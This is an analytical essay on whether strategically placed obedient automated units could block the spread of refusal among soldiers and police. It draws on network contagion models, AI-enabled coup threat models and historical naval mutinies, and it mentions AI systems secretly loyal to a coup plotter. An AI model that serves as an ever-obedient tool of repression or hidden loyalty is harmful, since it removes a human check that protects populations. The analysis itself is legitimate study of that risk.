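# Automated units as firebreaks against the spread of defection in armies and police

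## Why one unit's refusal depends on another's

Governments that turn soldiers or police against their own population rely on people who can refuse. Political scientists call such refusal defection, and it ranges from standing idle to joining the other side. Whether one unit refuses often depends on whether others have. In 1931, for example, crews of the Royal Navy's Atlantic Fleet at Invergordon, in Scotland, refused to put to sea because of a pay cut. The protest began to collapse once the ships were ordered back to their home ports, according to Anthony Carew's *Invergordon Mutiny*, a letter to the journal *Revolutionary History*. One sailor told his officer, "We're not sailing unless the other ships sail," and then politely asked whether they were going to.

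Carew quotes the remark to show how respectful the mutineers were, but it is also a clear case of conditional refusal. The sailor's decision depended on whether the other ships were sailing, which he did not know. The man he asked had good reason to want him to believe they were.

The dispute at Invergordon was about wages, and nobody there had orders to shoot anyone. The episode shows how one crew's decision to refuse can depend on what it expects other crews to do, but it is weak evidence of how soldiers reason when ordered to fire on a crowd.

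### Refusing alone and refusing together

Suppose an officer orders a hundred soldiers to clear a square of protesters, and most of them privately object. A soldier who refuses alone does nothing for the protesters, because the other ninety-nine will clear the square and can also arrest him. If eighty refuse, the square stays full and the remaining twenty are too few to arrest them. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, points out that armies have punished insubordination and desertion harshly for centuries. However, other soldiers usually have to carry out the punishment.

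Each soldier's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, Dragu and Lupu show with a simple model that repression becomes such a game once dissent is powerful enough. Agents who expect others to ignore an order to repress will ignore it too, and a leader who foresees this is less likely to give the order. They treat these expectations as a restraint on repression separate from sanctions and moral norms.

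A coordination game can have more than one stable outcome. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, explains this in an interview with the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers who hate a regime may still arrest its opponents, because each expects colleagues to do the same and to think badly of anyone who does not. These expectations are correct, so the arrangement holds. But the soldiers can switch to refusing if enough of them come to expect refusal from each other, even if none of them changes their mind about the regime.

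Fieldwork on the Syrian conflict is consistent with this. Albrecht, Koehler and Ohl (2016), in *From disaffection to desertion*, found that soldiers already had opinions about whether desertion was worth the risk, and that their close contacts persuaded them to act. In a later case study of desertion in civil war, *Going on the run*, Albrecht and Koehler (2018) concluded that moral objections built up over time but that soldiers' fear for their own safety was the more effective trigger. They meant the study to generate a theory, so it cannot settle the question. Still, both works suggest that objection can be common in a force long before anyone acts on it, and that a change in perceived risk is a large part of what leads soldiers to act.

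Other soldiers are only one source of that change. Dworschak, following earlier scholars, describes a bandwagon effect, in which the risk of defection surges when parts of a military conclude that they are on the losing side. His example is East Germany in 1989, where Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to stay idle during the uprisings spurred large-scale defections. Units that respond to the same outside signal can refuse at about the same time without having influenced each other. Similarly, in 1931, sailors at Rosyth, about a hundred miles south of Invergordon, protested at the same pay cut and, in Carew's judgment, needed no leadership from outside their own ships. From a distance this looks like a cascade, in which each refusal leads others to refuse. A barrier between units can interrupt a cascade, but it does not stop units from responding to a shared cause.

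Some forms of defection also depend more than others on other people joining in. In *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) use "shirking" for passive refusal, which means staying in post without doing the job. A group that shirks can partly deny that it is refusing. On the more troublesome ships at Invergordon, men mostly tried to avoid receiving a direct, individual command from an officer, presumably because disobeying one would have made a shared inaction a personal offence. They had reason to be cautious, since the navy afterwards weeded out 120 men.

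Desertion means leaving, which Dworschak notes one person can do alone, whereas a mutiny requires soldiers to coordinate. In the Syrian fieldwork, though, even people who could have left alone seem to have first reached a decision with those closest to them. Changing sides goes further than leaving, and it requires an opposition to join. Dworschak uses "defection" only for this. The wider sense is more useful here, because a ruler whose troops stay in barracks may be in as much trouble as one whose troops have joined the crowd.

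The form of defection a ruler should expect depends on whether the opposition is violent. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026) separates the forms and finds that nonviolent campaigns raise the likelihood of shirking, open criticism of the regime and withdrawal of support, while desertion and side-switching are more likely during violent campaigns. This narrows the 2016 brief, in which two of the same researchers reported that nonviolent tactics were much more likely to lead to defection in general. For a government facing peaceful crowds, the likely problem is therefore troops who do nothing. A neighbouring unit may find that hard to notice, since a platoon refusing orders can look much like one waiting for them.

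### A security force as a network

Network theory can describe who influences whom. Each person is a node, and a tie joins two people who take account of each other's behaviour. In a security force, there are many ties within a platoon, a ship or a police station, where people work and often eat and sleep side by side. There are far fewer between one such group and the next. Carew describes each ship at Invergordon as largely self-contained, with virtually no scope for central direction.

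Ties outside the formal organisation can also affect whether people obey. Eric Hundman and a co-author studied two officers, one in the Sino-French War of 1883–1885 and one in the Lebanese Civil War, and traced their disobedience to the overlapping social networks with which each identified. They also argue that scholars should study individual disobedience separately from mass desertion or the defection of a unit, which is a good reason not to assume that every refusal is caused by another or leads to one.

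A person's threshold is the number or fraction of their contacts who must refuse before they do. A soldier with a threshold of two refuses once two comrades have, whether she knows ten people in the force or fifty. A soldier with a threshold of one fifth needs two refusals among ten contacts but ten among fifty. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, explain that contacts who have not acted discourage a person from acting only when the threshold is a fraction. The decision to refuse an order to repress probably depends a good deal on the fraction, because colleagues who still obey might arrest anyone who refuses.

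Centola and Macy's main distinction is between simple and complex contagion. In a simple contagion one contact can be enough, as with a cold or a football score. A complex contagion needs at least two separate people to have acted first. What counts is the number of sources, however often each repeats itself, so a soldier who hears ten times from the same friend that refusing is safe has still heard it from one person. Centola and Macy give four reasons why some behaviour spreads in this way, and all of them apply easily to soldiers:

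- The act costs less, or achieves more, when others have already joined.
- A claim becomes believable when several people confirm it independently.
- Seeing several friends take part makes the act seem legitimate.
- Feeling builds up in a group that is gathered in one place.

News of a refusal can therefore spread differently from the refusal itself, because the news is usually a simple contagion and acting on it is usually a complex one. An entire army may know by evening that one battalion stayed in its barracks, and still no other battalion may follow. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) restates the general point that a network shaped to spread information quickly may be poor at spreading behaviour that needs reinforcement from several peers.

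The links between two otherwise separate groups form a bridge. If the only link between two regiments is a pair of brothers, the bridge is narrow. When one brother refuses an order, the other will hear of it, but that is only one example, and if he needs two before he refuses, he will keep obeying. A wide bridge has enough overlapping ties that several people on the far side each see several refusals. *Complex Contagions* (2017) reviews ten years of research on behaviour that people adopt only after several others have. It reports that a shortage of wide bridges slows the spread of such behaviour and can prevent a cascade entirely.

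Small changes to a bridge can have large effects. In *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) modelled networks in which every tie worked both ways and everyone was equally persuasive. In one example, moving a single tie without changing the size of the bridge stops a complex contagion from crossing in one direction but not the other. Tschofenig and Guilbeault also stress that the paths a contagion can take are hard to predict from a network's structure. If one tie can decide the outcome, a small error about who knows whom can make a prediction wrong.

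A blocked node is one that never defects, whatever its neighbours do. In *Kinetics of Social Contagion*, Ruan, Iñiguez and colleagues (2015) added such nodes to a standard threshold model and found that the more there were, the narrower the range of conditions under which a cascade could sweep the network. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) explains that ordinary people then have more blocked neighbours, so their thresholds are harder to reach, and that above a critical share of blocked nodes the rapid cascades disappear. A blocked node does not pass defection on, and any neighbour with a fractional threshold also counts it among those still obeying.

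### Many machines or a few in particular places

An automated unit is a robot, a group of drones or a software system that does a job a soldier or police officer would otherwise do. If it reliably obeys whoever commands it, it is a blocked node by design, meaning that defection cannot spread through it.

Most writing on the danger of such machines assumes large numbers of them. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that autonomous drones would give a dictator "an army that will never refuse an order", and named Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt among the rulers who lost power because their troops would not fire on the people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) distinguishes two ways a human security force can restrain a government. The force can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do, and it can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. According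 to Business Today (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly contrasted soldiers who can refuse unlawful commands with drone armies controlled by one person.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, sets out the argument most fully. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the administration and workers to run the economy, and this dependence spreads power around. Sufficiently advanced AI would make it feasible to replace all these people with systems loyal to one person. That would remove people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders, which the report considers a crucial check on power throughout history. The argument assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and that militaries and governments deploy it widely. Davidson and colleagues do not think machines would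 be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. They expect pressure to make military systems follow the law, but fear that leaders, or haste in a crisis, could overcome it.

An older objection is that no ruler can rely on weapons alone. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) raises this objection and concedes that leaders need large bureaucracies, whose staff want something in return for their support. This is a problem for the argument about full automation, at least until machines can do the administrative work too.

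The firebreak idea applies to a ruler who still needs most of his soldiers and police. The question is whether a few machines in particular positions could keep refusal from spreading among them. A firebreak is a set of blocked nodes or cut links that keeps a cascade from reaching the rest of a network.

If two units have a hundred soldiers each, and ten of the two hundred account for nearly all the close ties between the units, a ruler who replaces all two hundred with machines no longer needs anyone's consent. Replacing only the ten leaves the ruler dependent on the other 190, who are as free to refuse as before and dislike their orders just as much, but a refusal in one unit now has few human ties through which to spread to the other. While replacing many soldiers substitutes for their labour, replacing particular ones changes what the remaining soldiers see their contacts do, and this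 fails if both units have their own reasons to refuse.

The firebreak claim differs from the claim that a small number of automated units could be enough for a coup. Davidson and colleagues observe that a coup could succeed without automating the whole military, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when others did not intervene. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that it would be enough for a tenth of the AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the rest defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. That may well be right for a coup, where the plotter needs everyone else to stand still. But a ruler repressing a mass uprising needs soldiers to act, and if the rest stood still, the loyal tenth would have to control the population by itself. A firebreak has to keep the other nine tenths working, which is harder for a small number of machines to do.

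No published study appears to test the firebreak idea directly, though several come near it. Ruan and colleagues include blocked nodes in their model, but they vary the number of nodes rather than placing them strategically, and they study the spread of adoption in general. *Apparent strength conceals instability* (2013) models defection cascades among the factions of a state, where a cascade stops at the first faction with enough power to make continued cooperation worthwhile. That faction acts as a kind of firebreak, but because of the distribution of power, not because of who is in contact with whom. In *Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (2026), two generals divide their troops among battlefields, and each attacking soldier obeys or defects according to the perceived risk of capture. That risk falls as more attackers share a battlefield,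 so numbers can protect soldiers who obey as well as those who defect. In Leduc's (2026) model, punishment stops deterring people once enough have joined, but those people are protesters. Research on AI and authoritarian rule has mostly addressed other topics. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), for example, lists mass surveillance, predictive policing and the manipulation of information among the key domains.

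The case for taking firebreaks seriously therefore has to combine network theory, the history of armies and police forces that regimes tried to divide, and experiments on how people behave around machines. The links between these are inferences. The weakest is probably the assumption that seeing a machine obey will influence a soldier as much as seeing a comrade obey.

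## How a cascade starts, spreads and stops

Sociologists developed the basic model of cascades to explain crowds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) asked how many people will join a riot if each joins only after enough others have. Granovetter argued that how many others is enough, a person's threshold, depends on that person's own balance of costs and benefits. He applied the same reasoning to strikes, migration and walking out of boring lectures.

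### One threshold in a crowd of a hundred

Granovetter's main example is a crowd of a hundred people in a square, and it works just as well with soldiers. Each of a hundred soldiers has a different threshold, from 0 to 99, which is the number of others who must refuse before that soldier will. The soldier with a threshold of 0 refuses even if nobody else does. The soldier with a threshold of 1 sees this and refuses too, and those two refusals are enough for the soldier with a threshold of 2. The chain continues until all hundred have refused.

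If the soldier whose threshold is 1 is replaced by another whose threshold is 2, the first soldier still refuses, but nobody else will act on a single refusal, so the other 99 go on obeying. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He meant that a group's behavior is a poor guide to what its members want. A commander who sees one soldier refuse and 99 obey cannot tell whether the 99 are loyal or would have joined in after a second refusal.

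In both cases, let r(t) be the share of the group that has refused by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops at the first level where F(r) = r. The condition for a complete cascade in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) is that, for every whole number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The altered crowd fails this condition at L = 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

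The outcome therefore depends on how thresholds are spread around the average, and a small change in that spread can alter it abruptly. Granovetter also modelled a hundred people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number who joined rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly a hundred once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. He found no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, which comes from the shape of the curve.

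A cascade can also fail when plenty of people are ready to go first. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, compare two groups of ten with the same average threshold of 4.5. In one, the thresholds run from 0 to 9, and everybody acts. In the other, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, so the first five act at once and the rest never do. The paper covers the spread of misconduct through institutions such as police departments, which is close to the opposite of refusal, but the same arithmetic applies.

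Chance alone can create such gaps. Granovetter supposed a large population with 1% of people at each threshold from 0 to 99%, and drew random crowds of a hundred from it. A crowd has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of zero, so that no riot starts, and a further 14% chance of containing exactly one such person and nobody who would follow them. Just over half of all crowds therefore end with one rioter or none. If companies of soldiers were drawn at random from the same army, one could refuse an order and another obey it with no difference in morale.

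All of this assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the sharp threshold with a probability that rises smoothly around it, so that people sometimes act before their threshold is reached and sometimes hold back afterwards, with an average error rate of about 3%. In random groups of a hundred at Granovetter's tipping point, exact thresholds led participation to spread to nearly everyone in a quarter of the groups and to fail in the rest. When errors were allowed, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody acted early and filled the gap where the cascade would have stalled.

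Group size made a large difference. Groups of a thousand needed only about ten rounds, while the outcome for groups of ten remained very uncertain after a hundred. A small group tends to have wider gaps between its members' thresholds, and fewer people who might jump a gap by mistake. On this model, a regime that divides a large force into small groups whose members see only their own group would make some refusals stall that would otherwise have spread, but it would find it harder to predict which ones.

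### When each soldier sees only a few others

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone responds to everyone else, which he knew was unrealistic. In one variation, friends count twice as much as strangers. Suppose a soldier has a threshold of 50%, and 48 of the hundred people in the square have refused. If she counts everyone equally, she keeps obeying. But if she has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have refused, she perceives 63 refusals out of 120, or 52.5%, and she refuses too. Friendships can also stop a cascade. When Granovetter added them to his simulation of the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result under most of the settings he tried was a single rioter.

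In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) assumes that people see only their own contacts. A person with k contacts acts once the fraction of them who have acted reaches her threshold, φ. One contact is a fraction 1/k of the total, so a single acting contact is enough if φ is at most 1/k. Watts calls such a person vulnerable, and anyone with a higher threshold stable. A soldier with a threshold of one fifth is vulnerable if she has five contacts or fewer, and stable if she has six or more.

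Vulnerable people, who refuse after seeing just one contact refuse, matter most at the start. In a large, sparse random network, the first refuser's contacts rarely know each other, so at first hardly anyone sees two refusals, and refusal can spread only through vulnerable people. These people must also be connected to one another to produce what Watts calls a global cascade, which reaches a sizeable share of even an enormous network. If they are scattered among stable people, who need to see more than one refusal, each cascade stops after reaching a few people.

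Watts turned this into an exact condition. A tie from a refuser leads to someone with k contacts with probability proportional to k, because well-connected people have more ties. If that person is vulnerable, she refuses too, and her k − 1 other contacts see it. The cluster of vulnerable people can grow indefinitely if each tie leads, on average, to more than one new tie in this way. Let p(k) be the share of people with k contacts, ρ(k) the share of those people who are vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. The condition is that the sum of k(k − 1)ρ(k)p(k) over all k exceeds z.

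More contacts raise the first part of that sum, because each refuser reaches more people, but they lower ρ(k), because each person has more obeying contacts to weigh against one refusal. Global cascades therefore occur only within a certain range of contacts. When people have too few, refusal cannot spread far, and when they have too many, nobody responds to one refuser. Within that range, a cascade that has spread through the vulnerable cluster usually spreads to the stable people too, because they now see several refusals. In Watts's simulations of networks with 10,000 people, successful cascades were as large as the whole connected network.

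Near the upper edge of the window, cascades are very rare but huge. In one set of a thousand trials at that edge, Watts recorded a single global cascade, which spread to the entire network. Until then the network had looked stable, and the shock that triggered the cascade looked like all the others. If a real force were in this state, a long record of small refusals that didn't spread would be poor evidence that the next one wouldn't spread either.

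More varied thresholds widen the window, because some people with many contacts will also have low thresholds, so they will take up refusal easily and pass it on to many others. More variation in the number of contacts narrows the window, because people whose lack of contacts makes them vulnerable can pass refusal on to only a few others. Watts did not regard random networks as realistic, and his assumption that a person's contacts are strangers to one another clearly fails in a platoon, where most people know each other. The one-contact rule probably describes links between groups better than links within them.

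In the model, cutting ties between units removes routes by which refusal can spread, but it can also make a soldier quicker to refuse, because she has fewer contacts and each one counts for more. Suppose a soldier will refuse once a fifth of her contacts have, and four of her eight contacts are in a neighbouring unit that is obeying. If one contact in her own unit refuses, that is only an eighth of the total, and she keeps obeying. Without her ties to the other unit, the same refusal would be a quarter of the total, and she would refuse too.

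In two recent models, contact with people who have not acted can hold others back. Sharma and Singh (2026), in *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions*, simulate online networks in which a person's chance of acting depends on personal leaning, what contacts are doing and the share of the whole population that has acted. When a new behaviour reaches a tightly knit group through one member, that member is more likely to take it up if the group is small, because fewer inactive contacts hold her back. Harris and Topaz model two groups, one of which gives way more easily. In one case, this group would tip on its own, but full mixing with the other keeps both stable. As people come to listen mostly to their own group, the system passes a sharp limit and becomes unstable. If refusal works in the same way, a steady unit may be keeping a discontented one from refusing, and separating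 the two could allow the refusal to begin.

### Groups that refusal cannot enter

Morris's *Contagion* (2000) studies what stops a cascade in an infinite population where each person interacts with a finite set of others and responds to what they did in the previous round. Easley and Kleinberg's textbook chapter *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (2010) gives a version of Morris's result for finite networks.

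In their model, two people each receive a if both adopt the new behaviour, b if both keep the old one, and nothing if they differ. Someone who adds up these payoffs over all her contacts should switch when at least a fraction q = b/(a + b) of them have switched. If refusing together is worth 3 and obeying together is worth 2, then q is two fifths, and a higher payoff for refusing together would lower it.

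Call a group cohesive if every member has more than a fraction 1 − q of her contacts inside it. The theorem states that a cascade reaches everyone if and only if the people outside the initial set of refusers contain no cohesive group. The proof has two short parts:

- **A cohesive group keeps refusal out.** Suppose some member does refuse, and take the first one. Nobody else in the group had refused before her, so every refusing contact she had was outside it. But fewer than a fraction q of her contacts are outside, which is too few to reach her threshold. So there can be no first member who refuses.
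- **Nothing else stops a cascade.** Suppose refusal has stopped spreading and some people still obey. Each of them must have less than a fraction q of refusing contacts, or she would have refused too. So more than 1 − q of her contacts still obey. Those contacts all belong to the set of people still obeying, which is therefore a cohesive group.

If thresholds differ from person to person, the same proof works with each member's own threshold in place of q.

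Easley and Kleinberg illustrate this with a network of 17 people, each of whom adopts a new behaviour once at least two fifths of their contacts have. Starting from two people, the behaviour reaches five more in three steps and then stops at the edges of two groups. Each member of these groups has at most one third of their contacts outside the group, which is too few to make them switch. If the new behaviour becomes slightly more attractive and the threshold drops to one third, all 17 switch.

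A military unit could be in the same position. If each soldier has ten close contacts, eight of them in her own unit, and needs a quarter of them to refuse before she will, then refusals outside the unit won't spread into it. If the threshold falls to a fifth, refusals by her two outside contacts are enough. Thresholds might fall that much if soldiers who had expected only to disperse a crowd were ordered to fire on it. A barrier that has held under one order may therefore not hold under a harsher one.

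A cohesive group can keep refusal out even if its members are not loyal, and the ties that keep it out will spread it if it begins inside. In the 17-person example, winning over one well-placed member of a resistant group of seven brings in the other six, but winning over certain other members brings in no one else. How far a refusal spreads can depend as much on where it begins as on how many people join it at first.

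Harris and Topaz set a stricter test by asking when an institution can withstand any initial group of up to k people, wherever they are. For every person, the k strongest influences on her must add up to less than the pressure that would tip her. Then no k people can recruit even one more, so no cascade can begin. Harris and Topaz also show that this safety can conflict with coordination. Members must respond to each other to work together, but the exposure this creates must stay below the limit of the most easily moved person. In an army, the habit of watching and following comrades that makes a unit effective would also spread refusal through it.

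### Narrow bridges between tight units

The theorem uses fractional thresholds, but the argument is similar for absolute ones. If every soldier needs to see two contacts refuse before refusing, refusal can't spread into a unit from outside as long as no member has two contacts outside it. A force could meet this condition even with hundreds of ties between units, if no soldier had more than one.

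Centola and Macy argue that complex contagion, in which people join only after seeing more than one other person do so, depends on the width of the bridges in a network as well as their length. They found that as thresholds rise, long ties, which join people in distant parts of the network, can impede the spread. Suppose people stand in a ring, each tied to the two nearest on either side, and each needs to see two refusals before refusing. Two neighbours who refuse can set off the people next to them, who each know both, and so on around the ring. If one of these overlapping ties is replaced with a tie to the far side, the next person in line and the person at the far end of the new tie each see only one refusal, which is not enough to set off either of them.

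In a similar example from Easley and Kleinberg, two people in a tight group of six start a behaviour that others adopt only once at least half of their contacts have. The other four members adopt it. People in neighbouring groups who know one of the first two learn about it straight away but don't adopt it, and neither does anyone beyond them. A force made of tight units with few ties between them should contain refusal in the same way.

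Yet refusal can spread between units through only a few ties. Suppose each soldier will refuse only after seeing two others refuse. Soldier A knows two people in a unit that has refused, so she refuses. Her comrade B, who knows A and one person in the other unit, has then also seen two refusals and follows. Anyone in their unit who knows both A and B has now seen two refusals without needing any outside contact. The three ties between the units were enough because they led to two soldiers who knew each other. Had they led to three soldiers who did not, each would have seen only one refusal and none would have refused.

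Distance alone does not stop defection from spreading. The review *Complex Contagions* explains that strong ties tend to form wide bridges because close friends usually have friends in common, which is why many innovations have spread from one place to the next. But overlapping ties can also span long distances, as they do on social media. Tschofenig and Guilbeault find that one-way bridges become more common as people need more contacts before they adopt a behaviour, and that the behaviours requiring the most contacts tend to spread from the thinly connected edge of a network towards its core. If forces resemble their simulations, a headquarters with many contacts could be more exposed to refusal in outlying posts than those posts are to refusal at headquarters.

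There is good evidence that people behave this way in some activities, though none of it comes from soldiers under orders. *Complex Contagions* describes a trial across 200 villages in Malawi, where Beaman and colleagues tested different ways of choosing the first farmers to learn a new planting technique. Where they used a model of complex contagion to choose the farmers, the technique was 56% more likely to catch on than where they relied on local knowledge. For risky political action, Easley and Kleinberg cite Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the student campaign for civil rights in the American South in the 1960s. McAdam concluded that strong ties mattered more than weak ones in recruiting volunteers.

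Models of adoption should also be applied to refusal with caution. Karsai and colleagues, whose study the same review describes, followed the internet telephone service Skype for more than seven years. People took it up under the influence of their contacts but gave it up without any visible cascade. Leaving a telephone service is much safer than leaving an army, but stopping something does not have to spread in the same way as starting it.

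### When people sometimes act early

The argument that defection needs wide bridges to spread assumes that people never act below their thresholds. If a soldier who usually refuses only after two others have refused will occasionally do so after one, some defection can spread across a narrow bridge, and the question is how much.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2019) returns to the ring on which each of n people knows the two nearest people on either side and acts once two of those contacts have acted. Starting from two neighbours, the behaviour spreads around the whole ring in about n/2 rounds. Eckles and colleagues then keep the ties between next-door neighbours and replace the rest with random ones, leaving the average number of contacts unchanged. If everyone still strictly needed two adopting contacts, the behaviour could now get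 stuck, because someone next door to an adopter may have no other contact who has adopted. They therefore let a person with one adopting neighbour on the ring adopt with a small probability q in each round.

With this change, the random ties speed up the spread. Early adoptions slowly lengthen the stretch of the ring that has adopted. As the stretch grows, more random ties lead out of it, until two of them end at the same distant person. She has seen two adopters, so she adopts, and a new stretch begins around her. The time grows roughly in proportion to √n/q, where before it grew in proportion to n. For a fixed q, making the ring four times as long quadruples the time on the clustered ring but only about doubles it on the ring with random ties. In simulations with a thousand people, the spread was faster with random ties once q exceeded 0.0074, a chance of less than one in a hundred per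 round.

Eckles and colleagues argue that real people adopt before reaching their thresholds far more often than that. Field studies of social contagion, including some presented as evidence for complex contagion, find that many people adopt after a single contact does. When Eckles and colleagues simulated random rewiring in hundreds of real social networks, contagion also spread faster.

Another result in the same paper is more favourable to separation. The first few random ties slow the behaviour's spread, because each one removes some local reinforcement while there are still too few long ties for two to meet at the same person. The turning point is on the order of √n ties. The whole analysis uses absolute thresholds, and Eckles and colleagues note that with fractional thresholds, new ties in certain places can impede the spread. Refusal by soldiers probably depends partly on the fraction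 of their contacts who refuse, so the result is less certain to apply to them.

Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, replaced the strict threshold with two probabilities. Each exposure leads a person to adopt with probability p1 until they have met a set number of different adopters, and with a higher probability, p2, from then on. The strict threshold is the special case where p1 is 0 and p2 is 1. They compared a clustered ring with a random network across the range of p1 and p2 values.

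The model is easiest to understand in its first round. Suppose everyone has six contacts, reinforcement begins at three adopters, and three people who know each other have adopted. On the ring, the three have only six other contacts, but two of those six know all three adopters. On the random network, they have fourteen other contacts, each of whom knows only one adopter. If p1 is 0.2 and p2 is 0.8, the expected number of new adopters is about 2.9 on the ring and 2.8 on the random network. If p1 is zero instead, the ring gains 1.6 and the random network none. If p1 is 0.3, the ring gains 3.4 and the random network 4.2.

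Wan and colleagues found that, over whole simulations, random networks usually spread the behaviour at least as far as clustered ones. Even under the conditions that favoured them most, clustered networks were ahead by a 5% margin in only 22% of the parameter space. Their advantage shrank further when people stayed influential longer, had more contacts or needed more adopters before reinforcement began. It was then largely confined to behaviours that people almost never take up below that threshold and almost always take up above it.

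That 22% is a share of the possible combinations of p1 and p2, not of real behaviours. Refusing an order to repress could well fall in that minority, because following a lone refuser may mean arrest, which would keep p1 close to zero. Clustering also matters more when people soon stop influencing others. A refuser whom the military police remove within the hour has little time to influence anyone, while a refusing crew whose ship stays at anchor may influence others for days. None of these papers estimates the probabilities for soldiers, so where refusal falls is a guess.

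The neighbourhoods on a clustered ring overlap all the way round, which makes the ring in effect one long, wide bridge. A force divided into tight units is also clustered, but its units do not overlap. The dispute over whether behaviour spreads better on clustered or random networks therefore does not settle whether a regime can contain defection by separating its units. The later models add the idea that even a single tie between units carries a small risk of spreading defection, and that this risk builds up over time.

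Suppose one of the two brothers who are the only link between their regiments has refused. If the other has a 1% chance each day of following a single example, the chance that he does so within a month is about 26%. If he does, his comrades have seen one refusal, and each has a similar small chance of following it. Once one of them does, anyone who knows both men has seen two refusals, and refusal can spread in the ordinary way. So two unlikely events are enough for refusal to spread to the second regiment. If soldiers instead refused only when half of their ten contacts had, five people would have to act below their thresholds first, which is much less likely.

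Over a single day, however, the brother's chance is only 1%, and a regime that needs its troops to clear a square tonight may not care what they would do by next month. Separation that only delays refusal can therefore be enough for a short operation but useless in a long campaign. The delays are hard to predict because people also differ in how long they wait after reaching their threshold. *Complex contagions with timers* (Oh and Porter, 2018) added such waiting times to Watts's model. Making the waits vary, while keeping their average the same, lengthened the time the behaviour took to reach everyone in one small network and shortened it in another.

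Most of these models also treat refusal as permanent, but soldiers can return to duty, as the sailors at Invergordon did. Granovetter considered what might happen if people could drop out and move between groups. If a few people leave a group where most have joined, they may spread the behaviour elsewhere. If many leave, those who stay may have too few participants around them and drop out too, which he called a "reverse bandwagon". Small movements could therefore have a greater effect than large ones. He added that making this claim precise would take much more mathematical work.

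## The links that carry refusal between units

In a real force, most ties between units are by-products of ordinary work. Recruits train together and then go to different posts. Ships share ports and battalions share barracks. Signals staff in different units talk to each other every day for their job. Soldiers also have brothers, school friends and old neighbours elsewhere in the force, and most now carry a phone that can reach all of them. The mutiny of the Royal Indian Navy in February 1946 involved several of these links, and its records show when refusal reached each place and often how the news got there.

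The Royal Indian Navy, which served the British government of India, grew from about 1,500 sailors in 1939 to more than 21,000 by the end of 1945, according to Heritage Times. Davies's *Transnational connections and anti-colonial radicalism in the Royal Indian Navy Mutiny, 1946* describes how recruiters promised a job for life, probably in a technical trade, with a good chance of becoming an officer. Many recruits instead cleaned toilets and had little hope of rising beyond petty officer. A 1945 survey found that most of the flour for their bread was fit only for animals. After the war, the navy moved many of them into crowded shore barracks to wait for discharge.

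### From a signals school to the whole navy

The mutiny began at HMIS Talwar, a shore-based signals school in Bombay. It housed about 1,200 ratings (enlisted sailors), many of them trainees or men with nothing to do until their discharge. Lieutenant Surendra Nath Kohli, who served there, told the official Commission of Inquiry that the school had only ten executive officers. The website Indian History Collective reproduces his evidence in an extract from Pramod Kapoor's book on the mutiny.

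On 8 February the commanding officer, Commander King, lost his temper with some off-duty ratings and called them "coolies" and worse. Fourteen of them complained. King made them wait for his Saturday interviews, then warned them that a false complaint was a serious offence. On the evening of 17 February, ratings refused a meal they considered inedible. The next morning many refused breakfast and stayed away from parade.

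That same day, refusal reached the communication ratings who staffed a receiving station, the dockyard signal station and the office that handled all naval signals in Bombay. On 19 February it spread to barracks and ships across the port. *Mutiny in India! (1946)*, a transcription of newspaper reports from the time, includes an unofficial estimate that about 7,000 men were on strike by noon. The strikers formed a central committee. Troops arrived on 20 February, and the next day they fought the ratings at Castle Barracks for almost six hours. Vice Admiral Godfrey, the head of the navy, then threatened on All India Radio to use overwhelming force even if it destroyed the navy. The main Indian political parties advised the strikers to give up, and the strike committee surrendered on 23 February.

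Estimates of the mutiny's size range from about half the navy to nearly all of it. In 2015 the historian D. O. Spence put it at over 10,000 men in 66 ships and shore establishments. Open Magazine gives Kapoor's figures of 20,000 sailors, more than 75 ships and 20 shore establishments, and Davies also puts the number of sailors at nearly 20,000.

Heritage Times, drawing partly on the Commission's report, gives dates for the spread outside Bombay:

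| Place | First refusal | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Calcutta, HMIS Hooghly | 19 February | News of the strike at Talwar |
| Karachi, HMIS Hindustan and others | 20 February | News from signals ratings in Bombay, then an order from Delhi to sail |
| Aden, wireless station | 20 February | News of the strike in Bombay |
| At sea, HMIS Kathiawar | 22 February | Wireless news from Bombay and Karachi |
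| Andaman Islands, seven minesweepers | 22 February | Radio news, wireless appeals to join and Godfrey's threat |
| Jamnagar, HMIS Valsura | 25 February | A broadcast reporting that Valsura had not joined |

### What each link carried

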